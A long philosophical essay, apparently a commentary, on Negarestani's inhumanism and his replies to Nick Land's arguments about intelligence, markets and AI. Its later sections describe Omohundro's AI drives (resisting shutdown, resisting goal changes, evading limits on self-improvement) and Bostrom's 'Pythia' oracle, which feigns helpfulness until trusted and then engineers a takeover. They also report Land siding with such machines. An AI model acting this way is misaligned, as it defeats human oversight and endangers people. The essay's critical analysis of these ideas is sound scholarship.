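The second step treats humanity as a commitment that people undertake. Suppose a country commits itself to fair trials, and the people who draft the law are thinking mainly of honest judges. When a defendant doesn't speak the language of the court, it becomes clear that a fair trial also requires an interpreter. Later it becomes clear that prosecutors must hand over evidence they would rather keep. A government that refuses these requirements and still praises fair trials has, in Negarestani's terms, made an empty utterance. Making a commitment means asking "what else" it brings,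 and people learn the answer by going back and forth between what they say and what they do. So a single declaration can't settle what a commitment to humanity requires.

### Why nobody can see the end from the beginning

For the third step, Negarestani borrows the notion of non-monotonic inference from logic. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that if some premises entail a conclusion, the same premises plus any others entail it too. The engineer's inference from "the load test went well" to "the bridge is safe" is non-monotonic, as is most everyday reasoning. She must withdraw her conclusion when she learns that the testers used a three-tonne van, even though the test did go well.

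Negarestani combines this with abduction, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for guessing a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. People working out what humanity commits them to have to guess, try things and take some of them back. Negarestani concludes that the result will be "radically revisionary" of what we assume about ourselves.

That conclusion is too strong. Non-monotonic reasoners can lose conclusions, but the logic doesn't determine how many they will lose. Someone who infers that a bird can fly must take it back on learning that the bird is a penguin, but most birds do fly, and most such inferences hold up. Negarestani has shown only that our picture of ourselves might not survive. He also didn't need non-monotonic logic to show that consequences can surprise us, because mathematicians kept finding unexpected theorems in Euclid's geometry for two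 thousand years by deduction alone.

### Why only reason can revise reason

A neuroscientist could in principle explain every event in the brain of a pupil who writes that seven eights are 56. She could give the same kind of explanation for a pupil who writes 54. To find out which answer is correct, she would have to do the multiplication.

This is roughly what Negarestani means by the functional autonomy of reason. Like Sellars, he accepts that reasoning has natural and social causes but denies that they determine whether it is good. He adds that showing a belief to be wrong requires argument. Bribes, advertisements and blows to the head can also change people's minds, but they don't show that the original belief was wrong.

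Negarestani distinguishes norms from conventions, so although people argue in groups, a good reason is not just whatever the group accepts. A convention is a habit of conforming. In a sales department, for example, everybody might round forecasts up because everybody else does. A new analyst who refuses breaks the convention, but she can also tell her colleagues that they are all wrong, because a forecast should fit the evidence. The standard she appeals to is a norm, and people make norms binding by acknowledging them.

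Negarestani asserts this distinction more than he explains it. He thinks norms are at first implicit in what people do, but the sales department rounds up, so he needs to explain why its practice contains a norm of accuracy rather than a norm of rounding up. He could answer that the same people expect accuracy from their bank, their doctor and the firm's suppliers, and that they defend their forecasts to customers as accurate. On this answer, the analyst is holding them to a standard they already accept elsewhere.

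Negarestani's account of reasoning is a kind of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a thought because of what it does, whatever it is made of. He rejects both the early AI researchers' view that thinking is manipulating symbols according to explicit rules and the behaviourist view that it is a pattern in behaviour. Citing an argument of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, he says explicit rules can't be the foundation of thinking, because a person has to know how to apply a rule, and if that always took another rule, she could never begin.

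In his own version, pragmatic functionalism, Negarestani asks what someone must do to count as reasoning, then tries to break that ability down into simpler ones that are not yet reasoning. To claim that a tomato is red, for instance, a speaker must respond differently to red things and green things, stop calling the tomato green, accept that it is coloured, and be able to give a reason when a listener asks how she knows. A parrot can do the first. Someone who combines enough of these abilities in the right way is making claims. The essay doesn't work through a breakdown of this sort, so pragmatic functionalism remains a programme, which Negarestani extends to artificial agents in *Intelligence and Spirit*.

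Negarestani also writes that reason's main objective is "to maintain and enhance itself". The argument about correctness doesn't support this separate claim. Reasons are things that people give one another, and if everybody stopped giving them, no other agent would remain to pursue that objective.

### A Neanderthal at the public hearing

The following case is not Negarestani's, but it shows how one commitment can force out another.

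Suppose a population of Neanderthals had survived in a mountain valley that a government wants to flood for a reservoir. The officials hold two commitments. They think the state owes someone reasons before it takes her home, because she can understand them and answer back. They also think the state owes reasons only to members of our own species. While everyone they deal with is *Homo sapiens*, the two commitments never conflict, and the officials may not notice that they hold both.

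Then a Neanderthal who has learned their language comes to the public hearing. She points out that the surveyors measured the river in an unusually wet year, so the reservoir will probably never fill. The officials owe her a reply under the first commitment but not under the second.

The officials could keep the second commitment by revising the first, so that the state owes people reasons because of their ancestry. But ancestry doesn't explain why anyone would hold a hearing, as the original explanation did by saying that people can understand reasons and answer them. So the officials have better grounds for giving up the restriction to their own species.

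One of them might object that babies and people with severe dementia can't argue at a hearing either. This doesn't justify the restriction, because under the first commitment anyone who can give reasons is owed them, but people who can't may still be owed other things. The state can owe a baby protection because the baby can suffer. But Negarestani's definition of the human mentions only reason, so he has to derive that duty from something else.

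Nobody who drew up the two commitments was thinking about Neanderthals, and the officials settle the conflict by giving reasons. They drop descent from their picture of who counts and keep the rest. Sellars wrote that science can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all claims at once, and Negarestani's revisions are best understood the same way. After enough revisions, nothing of the original picture may remain, just as a crew can replace a whole ship one plank at a time. The sixth step is therefore possible but not inevitable, since people may keep finding good reasons to leave some parts unchanged.

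### Against a fixed essence, and against antihumanism

Conservative or essentialist humanists, as Negarestani calls them, hold that human beings have a fixed nature, given by biology or by God, and derive duties from it. Antihumanists answer that there is no such nature, that a human being is one animal or object among many, and that we should stop thinking of ourselves as special.

Negarestani's later summary for friends, *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, calls these two positions faces of the same coin. Both start from an inflated or deflated description of what humans are and draw a conclusion about what humans ought to do. That step requires norms, yet neither position mentions norms when it explains what a human being is. In the 2014 essay, he also argues that antihumanists inherit an assumption from theologians, who taught that people matter because God gave them a special rank. Antihumanists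 still assume that people's importance depends on such a rank, so when they remove God, they conclude that people don't matter much. Negarestani thinks people matter because they can take on commitments and revise them, which requires no special rank.

Negarestani says little about why anyone might be an antihumanist. *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2018) describes the critical posthumanists, among them Rosi Braidotti, Katherine Hayles and Cary Wolfe, who draw on antihumanist philosophy. They attack the old oppositions between mind and body or nature and culture because hierarchies of sex, class, race and species depend on them. Negarestani can point out that anyone who calls a hierarchy unjustified is already using a norm. But many of these writers could agree with him and still deny that humans have an essence. At most, he has shown that they need to explain their own standards. Negarestani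 himself takes his central image from Michel Foucault, usually counted among the antihumanists, who compared the figure of man to a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

Negarestani spends more of the essay on what he calls kitsch Marxism, the work of theorists who criticise every existing norm and never propose a new one. He thinks this amounts to antihumanism in practice, because people can test a norm properly only by trying to build a better one.

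### What revision keeps

Negarestani says at the start of the essay that inhumanism strips away the supposedly evident features of the human while "preserving certain invariances". He doesn't list these invariances, though a good deal depends on what they are.

The shortened version does name what is essential: the capacities of human beings to determine and revise themselves by reasoning about what is true and what to do. So revision has to preserve only the ability to revise. The list includes neither kindness nor the body. Negarestani could say that people will keep kindness if they have good reasons to, and they probably do, but this protects kindness less than most people would want. A successor that revised away all concern for people would still have kept everything on the list.

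A reasonable person might not always keep the ability to revise a commitment. After the Nazi dictatorship, the drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution had excellent reasons for including a clause that barred any later amendment of its principle of human dignity. Yet Negarestani writes that people ought to update any commitment that prevents revision, and discard it if they can't. Taken literally, this means Germans ought to drop the clause. He could answer that the clause binds only their legislators and that Germans remain free to argue about it. That seems right, but then his rule covers much less than he suggests, because people can argue about practically anything.

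The other troubling phrase is that reason has a revisionary programme "over which human has no hold". This could mean that nobody can decree what counts as a good reason, just as mathematicians can't decree that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), and nobody is less free as a result. Or it could mean that the process of revision continues whether people want it or not, which would make it look a lot like Land's runaway loop.

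Only the first reading follows from Negarestani's argument. Reasons change what people do only if somebody takes them up, and he says that revision needs communal assessment and that rationalism is no substitute for a political project. But he also warns that those who refuse to adapt to the evolution of reason will end in "cataclysm", which belongs to the second reading. He prefaces the shortened version by saying he now has critical objections to it, but doesn't say what they are.

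### Bakker: norms as a blind spot

R. Scott Bakker, a fantasy novelist who writes philosophy on his blog Three Pound Brain, thinks Negarestani is loyal to something that doesn't exist. In *The Rise of the Machines* (April 2014), published a few weeks after the essay, Hickman praised Bakker's "brilliant critique" of it. Bakker had been developing the underlying argument for some years.

Bakker's argument starts from how little a brain can know about itself. Bakker (2012) cites an estimate that the human brain performs about 38,000 trillion operations per second, of which only a minute fraction reaches awareness. The brain's description of its own thinking therefore has to leave out nearly all the causes. An audience that can't see the strings may think a puppet is moving itself, and in Bakker's view we make the same mistake about our own minds. Personal identity and meaning appear to be more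 than mechanism because we lack the information that would show us the mechanism. Bakker extends this to norms, calling normative judgements "ways our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity" (quoted in Footnotes2Plato's *unnecessary mechanism a reply to r scott bakker*, 2013).

This objection is more serious than the familiar complaint that scientists have never found a norm. The philosopher of neuroscience Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, has a good answer to a similar complaint about mental representation. She argues that if scientific explanations may refer only to causal processes, their failure to account for an ordinary notion of representation doesn't count against the notion. Similarly, a silent metal detector doesn't show that there is no wood in the ground. But Bakker also offers an explanation of why creatures like us would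 believe in norms whether or not there were any, and Chirimuuta's answer doesn't address it.

Some reply that Bakker refutes himself. Footnotes2Plato cites against him Alfred North Whitehead's remark about scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purposes. Brassier's argument against the eliminativists also applies, since "mischaracterizes" implies that some characterisations are correct. Bakker is used to this reply, and in *Reason, Bondage, Discipline Bakker on Brassier* (2015) he takes Brandom's main argument to be that causal explanation can't replace talk about norms. Someone on Bakker's side can grant this and still deny that the philosophers' theory of norms is true. People also find it hard to stop saying that the sun rises, but this isn't evidence about astronomy.

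Negarestani's better reply is that he locates norms between speakers. Bakker's argument is about self-knowledge, and the lorry driver doesn't need to look inside the engineer's head, or his own, to notice that she has called the bridge safe and refused to drive over it. Bakker does extend his suspicion to how people understand each other. In *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, an interview in Šum, he calls human social cognition "radically heuristic", meaning that we rely on shortcuts that ignore the causes of one another's behaviour. He may well be right, but a shortcut that lets people catch each other's mistakes does what Negarestani wants from reason. Negarestani agrees that simpler abilities underlie reason, and his argument doesn't require the participants to know how their brains do it.

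A heuristic is a shortcut that works in the conditions it suits and can fail badly outside them. Bakker fears a "semantic apocalypse", in which technology changes those conditions so much that people can no longer rely on shared meanings. If he is right that we understand each other through heuristics, people who rebuild their own minds could damage the ability they would need to tell whether the rebuilding had gone well. Negarestani expects the ability to reason to survive revision, but he gives no argument for this in the essay.

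### Who are "we"?

Negarestani complains that whenever someone says "us", the kitsch Marxist will recite "who is 'us'?" He treats the question as a reflex, but an essay in the journal Glass Bead, which is otherwise friendly to inhumanism, gives good grounds for asking it seriously.

Negarestani quotes Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and critic of colonialism. In *Black Skin, White Masks*, Fanon describes how scientists reluctantly conceded that Black people were human, with the same anatomy and tissues as white people. He then expected reason to win everywhere, but found that white people agreed in the abstract while remaining "intractable" on certain points, and he says that reason was absent whenever he was present.

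The Neanderthal example has the same weakness. It assumes that officials who see a contradiction will give up one side of it, but the people Fanon describes kept both. When Negarestani says that we are obliged to resolve incompatible commitments, he means that we ought to, but people can fail to do so for centuries. Brandom's picture of speakers who keep score of one another's claims has a further problem, because speakers who don't recognise someone as a participant won't count her objections.

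Negarestani has part of an answer, since he says that people construct the boundaries of "we" and can negotiate them. In the shortened version he calls the title "human" a transferable entitlement, which anything that meets the criteria of rational agency can acquire, whatever its ancestry. By this standard the people who excluded Fanon were wrong, which wouldn't follow if "human" meant whoever the group recognises. But somebody has to apply the criteria, and slaveholders often defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were deficient in reason.

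The Glass Bead essay also discusses a more radical critic, Frank B. Wilderson III, a theorist of what he calls Afro-pessimism. He holds that humanist thought depends on excluding Black people. Its stories of redemption make sense only by contrast with someone who can't be redeemed, and Black people have had to fill that role. If so, extending the title of human to more groups won't help, because the category always needs someone outside it. Negarestani's category excludes sentient creatures that can't reason, but it doesn't obviously have to exclude any people. Wilderson's claim that it must is more a reading of history than a proof.

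The essay separates theoretical inhumanism, which revises our picture of ourselves, from practical inhumanism, the callous treatment of other people, and argues that the first works against the second. It doesn't try to refute Wilderson. It takes feminism as a model. According to the xenofeminists' manifesto, to call reason patriarchal by nature is "to concede defeat", and because men have dominated science, feminism has to be a rationalism. The essay raises the possibility that the same holds for race, which has no scientific basis either, but cautions against too neat a parallel.

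The essay ends with the claim that people shut out of politics and intellectual life are now the best placed to reinvent reason. "Best" may go too far, since exclusion also deprives people of schooling and time. But Negarestani ought to accept that those who suffer from a contradiction in other people's commitments notice it sooner than those who benefit. Asking "who is 'us'?" is therefore a way of looking for conflicting commitments, which makes it one of the more useful things a rationalist can do.

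Negarestani (2025), in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, takes the danger more seriously than he did in 2014. He grants that a creature able to revise itself "can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths". He proposes procedures and institutions that expose claims to counterargument and possible refutation. People can cheat in these too, but he argues that cheating only makes sense where there are rules to break, so it doesn't show that rules are a disguise for power. He doesn't mention Fanon, who lacked a hearing in which his objection counted, but he now treats the right to such a hearing as part of reason.

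### The inhuman inside the human

The 2025 essay began as a request that Negarestani restate "The Labor of the Inhuman" in opposition to Land, and it mainly clarifies the title. The inhuman, he writes, is "a vector inside the human, the power of revision", not a thing outside the human. He accepts that there is an outside. Reality always exceeds any finite account of it, and this keeps forcing people to revise. But what comes from outside has no authority until people can check it and argue about it.

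Readers of the 2014 essay could easily have taken inhumanism for something like Land's invasion by an artificial intelligence, because Negarestani described it as "a force that travels back from the future". His argument doesn't require anything to travel back in time. People discover late what an early commitment involved and reinterpret it accordingly, as lawyers now read old guarantees of a fair trial as having required an interpreter all along. Negarestani still speaks of a wave that washes away the portrait of the human in the sand, but he now stresses that a new one can be drawn.

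Some critics think this still makes human limits look too much like defects. *The philosophical disability of reason*, published in *Radical Philosophy*, accuses Negarestani of blaming philosophers for the doubt about reason's powers that created philosophy. Chatonsky, in *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude*, responds to the 2025 essay by proposing a third inhuman, a finitude that belongs neither to a fixed human essence nor to Land's outside. Negarestani's remark that reality exceeds our accounts partly answers these critics, but he still treats limits mainly as occasions for the next revision.

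The clarification is less reassuring to anyone worried about the future of our species. It places the power of revision inside the human, but Negarestani has already said that an animal or a machine could qualify as human. "Inside the human" therefore means inside anything that reasons, of which *Homo sapiens* is only the example we know.

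## Land's arguments that intelligence needs no outside norm, and the replies

If anything that reasons can count as human, as Negarestani holds, then a machine that replaced our species would still have to answer for what it did. Land was arguing the opposite at about the same time. He contributed the essay "Teleoplexy" to *#Accelerate*, and in 2013 and 2014 he published a series of short posts about artificial intelligence on his blog, Outside in. The posts are easier to argue with than his 1990s writing because most of them have premises and a conclusion.

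Negarestani did not answer Land's four main arguments one by one until December 2025, in the essay that also clarified what he meant by the inhuman. He warns his audience that he won't be polite, and he calls Land's position "a mysticism in tactical clothing", but most of his replies are good.

### Intelligence and final goals

Several of the posts attack the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, along which agents can vary freely. The usual example is a machine far more intelligent than any person that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

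*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points out that the orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but is narrower. It concerns a machine's final goals and doesn't assume the machine has anything like ethics. Bostrom also claims only that combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not that they are all equally likely. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

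Land started from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's (2008) argument that machines with very different final goals would share certain drives. In Omohundro's example, a robot built only to play chess has a reason to avoid being unplugged, get more computing power and improve its own program, because all of these lead to more or better chess. Bostrom could agree, since for him these are instrumental goals and the robot's final goal is still chess.

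### The machine that improves itself

In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), Land turns Omohundro's drives into an argument that there are no other goals worth talking about. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post of 2017, quotes the central passage. With the steps numbered, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost any final goal gives an agent the same drives, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources.
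2. Nature has never produced a final goal except by letting an instrumental one outgrow its use.
3. These drives are therefore the only real purposes there are.
4. The drive that serves all the others is the drive to become more intelligent.
5. An intelligence that aims at improving itself will out-compete one that aims at anything else.
6. So intelligence needs no goal from outside itself, and it will eventually throw off any goal that somebody gives it.

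Pollack finds step 2 plausible, since loyalty and love presumably spread because they helped our ancestors raise children. But step 3 doesn't follow. If loyalty has outgrown its use and people now want it for its own sake, it has become a real purpose, whatever its origin. Pollack also doubts that Land can know there are no purposes outside nature. If there are none, Pollack says he may choose any goal he likes, including loving his neighbour, and Land's naturalism gives him no reason to choose intelligence instead.

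Omohundro's argument raises a problem for step 5. The chess robot improves itself to get better at chess, and a paperclip machine would improve itself to make more paperclips. Land's contest is therefore between two machines that improve themselves, one of which also has another goal. Either would plausibly beat a machine that refused to improve, but it is much less obvious that the machine whose only goal is self-improvement would beat the other.

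Land could say that the paperclip machine's goal is a burden, because the machine has to use some of its metal and computing power to make paperclips and has to check that each upgrade preserves the goal. This might matter in a close race, though the machine could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left. Omohundro also expects that such machines will usually resist changes to their goals, because a chess robot that lost its goal of playing chess would play less of it. Land leaves this drive out of his list, and it counts against his argument.

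Omohundro does support Land on another point. He argues that trying to stop a system from improving itself will lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures. Nor, he argues, would it be enough to make the system reluctant to improve itself. A machine with a "revulsion" to changing its own code would still achieve its goals better if somebody improved it, so it has a reason to look for a way around the revulsion, perhaps by building another machine. This is a serious objection to controlling a machine simply by forbidding it to improve.

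Negarestani's objection applies even if the prediction in step 5 is true. To say that one intelligence will out-compete another is to say which one selection will favour, and he adds that this "is not a justification". The engineer who called the bridge safe because she wanted her lunch could win every contract by answering faster than her rivals, and she would still not be entitled to her answers.

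This is correct, but Land can accept it. In "Will-to-Think", he ends a discussion of who has the better argument by asking who is going to win, and that can be the only question he cares about. But then he has no use for words like "improvement" and "stupidity", which he relies on constantly.

### "Selected" and "selected for"

Negarestani's second objection is that a trait may be common among survivors without being the reason they survived, which limits what Land can infer from the winners we can already see. He takes this objection from *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

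Suppose a recession closes most of the restaurants in a city, and nearly all the survivors have blue awnings. They survived because they owned their buildings and paid no rent, and the builder who sold to them happened to fit blue awnings. The recession selected restaurants with blue awnings, but it selected *for* owning the building. A restaurateur who painted her awning blue in response would be wasting her money. To find out which trait mattered, she would have to ask how a restaurant with only one of them would have done.

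Land thinks the history of capitalism shows a process selecting for intelligence. Negarestani replies that the firms and machines that prevailed had many traits in common. They may have been cheaper, better connected to governments, or earlier. Until somebody identifies the mechanism and compares the alternatives, calling the process "selection" only describes what happened and doesn't explain it.

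Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini went much further and concluded that the theory of natural selection is in serious trouble, which few biologists accepted. Negarestani doesn't need that conclusion. His objection works well against readings of history but less well against the forecast, because in step 5 Land names the trait that is supposed to matter, and it is easy to see how greater intelligence might help a machine win. Land has little evidence for the forecast, but he doesn't confuse the two kinds of selection in making it.

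When Land's defenders say that the matter is more complex than this, Negarestani advises his audience to "treat it as a tell". He then asks the defenders for mechanisms and counterfactuals, which is fair. But a "tell" is a symptom, and elsewhere in the essay he complains that Land treats objections as symptoms.

### Can reasons win?

Winning isn't the same as being right, but it doesn't follow that whoever is right will win, and Negarestani never claims to have shown that. Checking for mistakes takes time, so a group of people or machines that stops to hear objections may lose to a group that doesn't, which can win without having a better argument.

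In a partial answer, he objects to treating the market's version of selection as though it were reality itself, and draws instead on the work of Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who developed an early general theory of organisation. For Bogdanov, selection happens wherever some connections last and others break, and the outcome depends on an environment that people can remake. Two organisations may each be a large part of the other's environment, as a port and a shipping line are, and selection may then favour a pair that coordinates well over a pair that fights.

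In the bridge example, this means people can arrange for careless engineers to lose. A town could pass a law that makes engineers pay when a bridge falls down, and then giving the quick answer over lunch would lose them money. Carefulness wouldn't have to win in an unregulated market first, because people could give reasons for the law, pass it, and so change what the market selects.

This is a good answer where somebody can make and enforce rules. It is weaker between rival states or companies with no common authority, which is where most people expect the race to build powerful machines to take place. There, the careful party has to persuade the others to accept rules before it loses, and the argument from Bogdanov includes no method for doing this.

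### Pythia

Land calls a machine in one of Bostrom's scenarios Pythia, after the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi. Its makers try to keep it safe by only letting it answer questions, and they reward good answers by pressing a button. The machine answers helpfully until people trust it. Then, when somebody asks for a cure for a rare disease, it supplies the design of a virus that converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button. Bostrom meant this as a warning. In "Pythia Unbound", Land sides with the machine, except that he wants it to pursue greater intelligence instead of button presses.

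In "Will-to-Think", Land argues that we are all on Pythia's side already, because a better mind would deal better with any problem we have. So anything we want consistently "leads through Pythia". He concludes that we really want Pythia.

Negarestani calls this a textbook non sequitur. He needs oxygen to write, he says, but that doesn't mean he really wants oxygen rather than writing. In his view, the meaning of "want" shifts from a goal, to something we can't avoid on the way to that goal, and finally to our true desire.

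Land makes the step sound like economics by alluding to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who explained how indirect methods of production can yield more. A farmer can fetch water from a spring in his cupped hands, spend a day making a bucket first, or spend several weeks laying a pipe to his house. Each method delays his first drink longer but eventually gives him more water. But he lays the pipe to get water, however long it takes and however completely he comes to depend on it. If the only route for the pipe crosses a neighbour's field, he depends on the neighbour too, so he has reason to get a legal right of way. Negarestani similarly argues that if we can't avoid passing through Pythia, the sane response is to demand the right to contest the route or find another.

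So the inference fails, and the premise isn't quite true either. Some things people want aren't problems for a better mind to solve. Someone who wants to finish a crossword doesn't get what she wants if a machine fills it in, and parents who want to bring up their children don't want the most competent intelligence to do it for them.

Land doesn't need the conclusion for his forecast, however. A writer who needs oxygen will secure it before she writes anything. Likewise, if governments, hospitals and armies all need more capable machines for their different purposes, they will build them, even if nobody wants them for their own sake. Negarestani shows that depending on something doesn't mean being devoted to it, but a society can still become very dependent on something it never wanted.

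### Gandhi's second pill

"Will-to-Think" also contains a better argument, which Negarestani doesn't discuss. It starts from a thought experiment popular among people who worried about AI. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he can see that he would kill them if he took it. The moral is that an intelligent agent will protect its present goals.

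Land thinks this is too easy, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do. He imagines a second pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since only the mind he would have afterwards could think the changes through. Land asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks "no" is the only stable answer, because anyone who argues for "yes" is relying on thinking and has already conceded that thinking comes first.

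The rationalists have to take this seriously because they believe something close to it. Negarestani says that only reason can revise reason, and that nobody who commits to humanity can see in advance where the commitment will lead. So he can hardly advise Gandhi to refuse the pill merely because it might change Gandhi's values.

But Land's argument works only if "thinking" and "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout. Arguing that we should never trust arguments is self-defeating, whereas we can consistently argue against putting ourselves in the hands of a particular mind more capable than ours. It is normal to use our judgement to decide how far to rely on a greater intelligence, as when a widow concludes that a much cleverer financial adviser shouldn't control her savings.

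Gandhi also has more than two options. He could ask for a smaller dose, or wait and talk to somebody who had already taken the pill. A rationalist cares how the change comes about. If Gandhi gives up a belief after hearing an objection, he can tell his friends what the objection was, and they can judge it. If he wakes up with new values, he may have excellent reasons for them, or the pill may have damaged him, and his friends can't tell which until he has answered their questions in a way they can follow. On this view, the second pill would be acceptable to the extent that Gandhi could take it in steps and explain himself after each one. This is an inference from what the rationalists say about revision, since none of them seems to have written about the pill.

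Land would object that a mind far enough ahead of ours couldn't explain itself to us, any more than Gandhi could explain satyagraha to a dog. That may be true, but then we couldn't tell a mind that was far ahead from one that had gone wrong, and "trust intelligence" would no longer be useful advice.

### Teleoplexy and price

In the *#Accelerate* essay, Land applies the idea to the whole economy. Teleoplexy is his word for the self-reinforcing growth of techno-capital, in which means become ends. He writes that "Acceleration is techonomic time", using an adjective that combines technology and economics. According to non.copyriot's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, the second half of that adjective also recalls a kind of game in which the players' moves change the rules. The comparison fits Land's view that capitalism has no fixed design and alters its own workings as it runs.

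The argument goes like this:

1. Technology and capital form the loop that Land had already described in the 1990s, in which each speeds up the other.
2. As the loop runs, the things we associate with intelligence increase, including complexity, efficiency and the ability to get things done.
3. The loop keeps track of its own progress through prices, above all the prices of capital assets, and money moves accordingly.
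4. Teleoplexy is therefore "indistinguishable from intelligence", and the market measures its improvement without anyone having to judge it.

Step 3 uses a respectable idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He pointed out that when tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why. No planner could have collected the information and told them all. Land extends this idea to the future. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so money flows now towards whatever they think will grow.

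Negarestani replies that price "is a signal, not a reason". A price records what people paid under particular conditions, including who had power over whom and who knew what. Suppose that one company owns both the mill and all the houses in a remote town. An investor can learn from its wages and rents exactly how much the company can get out of people who have nowhere else to go, but not whether the arrangement is good or makes intelligent use of those people.

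Land partly anticipates this. He thinks governments distort prices by managing money, and he expects a monetary system that is almost certainly less political, and probably digital, to give the process a clearer measure of itself. But the mill owner doesn't need a central bank to distort prices. Even a market free of coercion weights people's wishes by how much money they have, so a price can never be a neutral measure of what is worth doing.

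Perhaps Land doesn't mind, because he isn't interested in human wishes, but then it is harder to say what the price measures. An asset is worth what it will earn, and it earns what people will pay later, so the market is measuring its own growth by its own growth. Housing bubbles also work like this for a while. Banks lend against houses because prices are rising, and the lending pushes prices up further. This loop keeps everyone involved busy, but few people would call it intelligent. If Land replied that the crash is how the market corrects itself, he would be saying that the earlier prices were wrong, and his only standard for that is later prices.

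Land in a way admits the difficulty, since he describes the improvement as absolute but obscure. Negarestani objects to "obscure", arguing that if nobody can say in what respect something has improved, people can obey the process that produced it but can't defend the result as better.

Negarestani is also scornful of how Land finds meaning in commercial accidents. In *Templexity* (2014), a short book about Shanghai and time travel, Land makes much of the film *Looper*, in which a man from the future advises the hero to go to China. The film had a Chinese co-producer, which obviously influenced the story. Land reads the arrangement as the future working through the market. Negarestani thinks Land is treating an ordinary business deal as a prophecy, and it's difficult to disagree with him.

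Whether the loop is "indistinguishable from intelligence" depends largely on definitions. Land elsewhere uses the word for anything that pushes a system towards improbable, ordered states and corrects itself by its results, which is so broad that it covers ant colonies as well as markets. Negarestani says that an intelligence nobody can make intelligible isn't one. That is too narrow, because a chess program may find a winning move that no grandmaster can explain, and it would be odd to deny that the program is good at chess. Neither definition settles whether the market has any authority over us.

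The loop may not lead where Land thinks. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on the concept of capital in his philosophy, accepts that he follows real tendencies in capitalism but contrasts his vision of a technological singularity with the climate crisis. A process that rewards growth can use up the conditions it depends on before it produces anything superintelligent. That extrapolation is at least as natural as Land's, and the price of coal barely reflected the risk.

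Most of these replies leave Land's description of the loop intact. Prices do move enormous resources towards machines without anybody having decided that this is best. Negarestani accepts that a mechanism can produce a trajectory, and denies only that it can justify one.

### Tools that take over

Land's remaining argument comes from "Monkey Business", a 2013 post directed at other members of neoreaction, an anti-democratic current to which Land also belonged. One of them, Michael Anissimov, had written that the economy must serve something beyond itself. Pollack explains the ordinary version of this idea with food. We eat in order to live, and an economy that treated food production as the point of life would mistake a means for an end.

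Land agrees that modern capitalism reverses means and ends, and he approves. In his account, people made tools for purposes they already had, and the tools then came to dominate social life. The purposes they displaced were mostly those evolution gives apes, such as competing for status and mates. Anyone who deplores the reversal, he argues, therefore wants something more intelligent to go on serving something less intelligent, which he calls "advocacy for the perpetuation of stupidity".

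Pollack thinks there are two possible replies. Either the economy is subordinate to a purpose above nature, which he thinks would have to be God, or there is no such purpose and people may choose their own. In both cases he says he sides with the monkeys, meaning humans.

The rationalists don't accept that the choice is between God and an arbitrary preference, because they think people can argue about ends as well as means. Negarestani replies to Land that practical reason is compatible with optimisation but governs it by norms, and so has to distinguish what is useful for a purpose from what people can justify.

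That is more a statement than an argument, but an example shows what he has in mind. Suppose a hospital sets a target of seeing every emergency patient within four hours of arrival, so that people don't suffer while they wait. After a year, the managers discover that they can meet the target by keeping patients outside in the ambulances, where the clock doesn't start. The target has turned from a means into an end. A nurse can object to this without opposing targets or defending stupidity. She is being more intelligent than the managers, because she remembers what the target was for.

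Land can counter with reversals of means and ends that hardly anybody deplores. Geometry began as a way of measuring fields and cooking as a way to make food digestible, and people now pursue both for their own sake. Negarestani shouldn't deplore such reversals either, since he wrote in 2014 that reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself, which sounds a lot like Land's idea that intelligence aims only at more intelligence.

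So some reversals are good and others are bad, and someone has to judge which are which. Mathematicians can explain to an outsider why geometry is worth doing for its own sake, but the hospital managers can't explain why keeping sick people in ambulances is worth doing at all. Land is right that an old purpose has no special authority merely because it came first, and Negarestani already accepts this in his account of inhumanism. But it doesn't follow that a new purpose has authority merely because it replaced the old one.

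### Letting events decide

Land's suspicion that discussion doesn't settle anything underlies all four arguments. In a post called "Science", he claims that natural science exists only under capitalism, and that the two share a principle. In his view, a theory fails because an experiment goes against it and a firm fails because it runs out of money, whether or not anyone agrees. He sums up the implied contract as a threat: "if you insist upon an argument, then we have to fight".

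Scientists would recognise some truth in this. A physicist can't talk a bad result away, and a theory that could survive any experiment wouldn't be worth much. Negarestani mainly objects that people did science before capitalism and outside it. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and physicists.

The more important problem is that an experiment's result doesn't by itself show what was tested. The load test on the lorry driver's bridge seemed to settle the matter until somebody asked how heavy the van was. Scientists have to agree on what a theory predicted and whether the apparatus worked before they can know whether a result counts against the theory. They reach that agreement by arguing, and the argument is worth having because of the experiment.

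Le, who defended Land in 2019, sums up the attitude in the phrase "only time will tell". Negarestani replies that people who say this are giving a reason while pretending that reasons are out of date. He also draws an objection from a puzzle set by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs two forks to eat. Without some rule for sharing, they may all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, and then nobody eats, however long they wait. Other arrangements let some philosophers eat while a neighbour starves.

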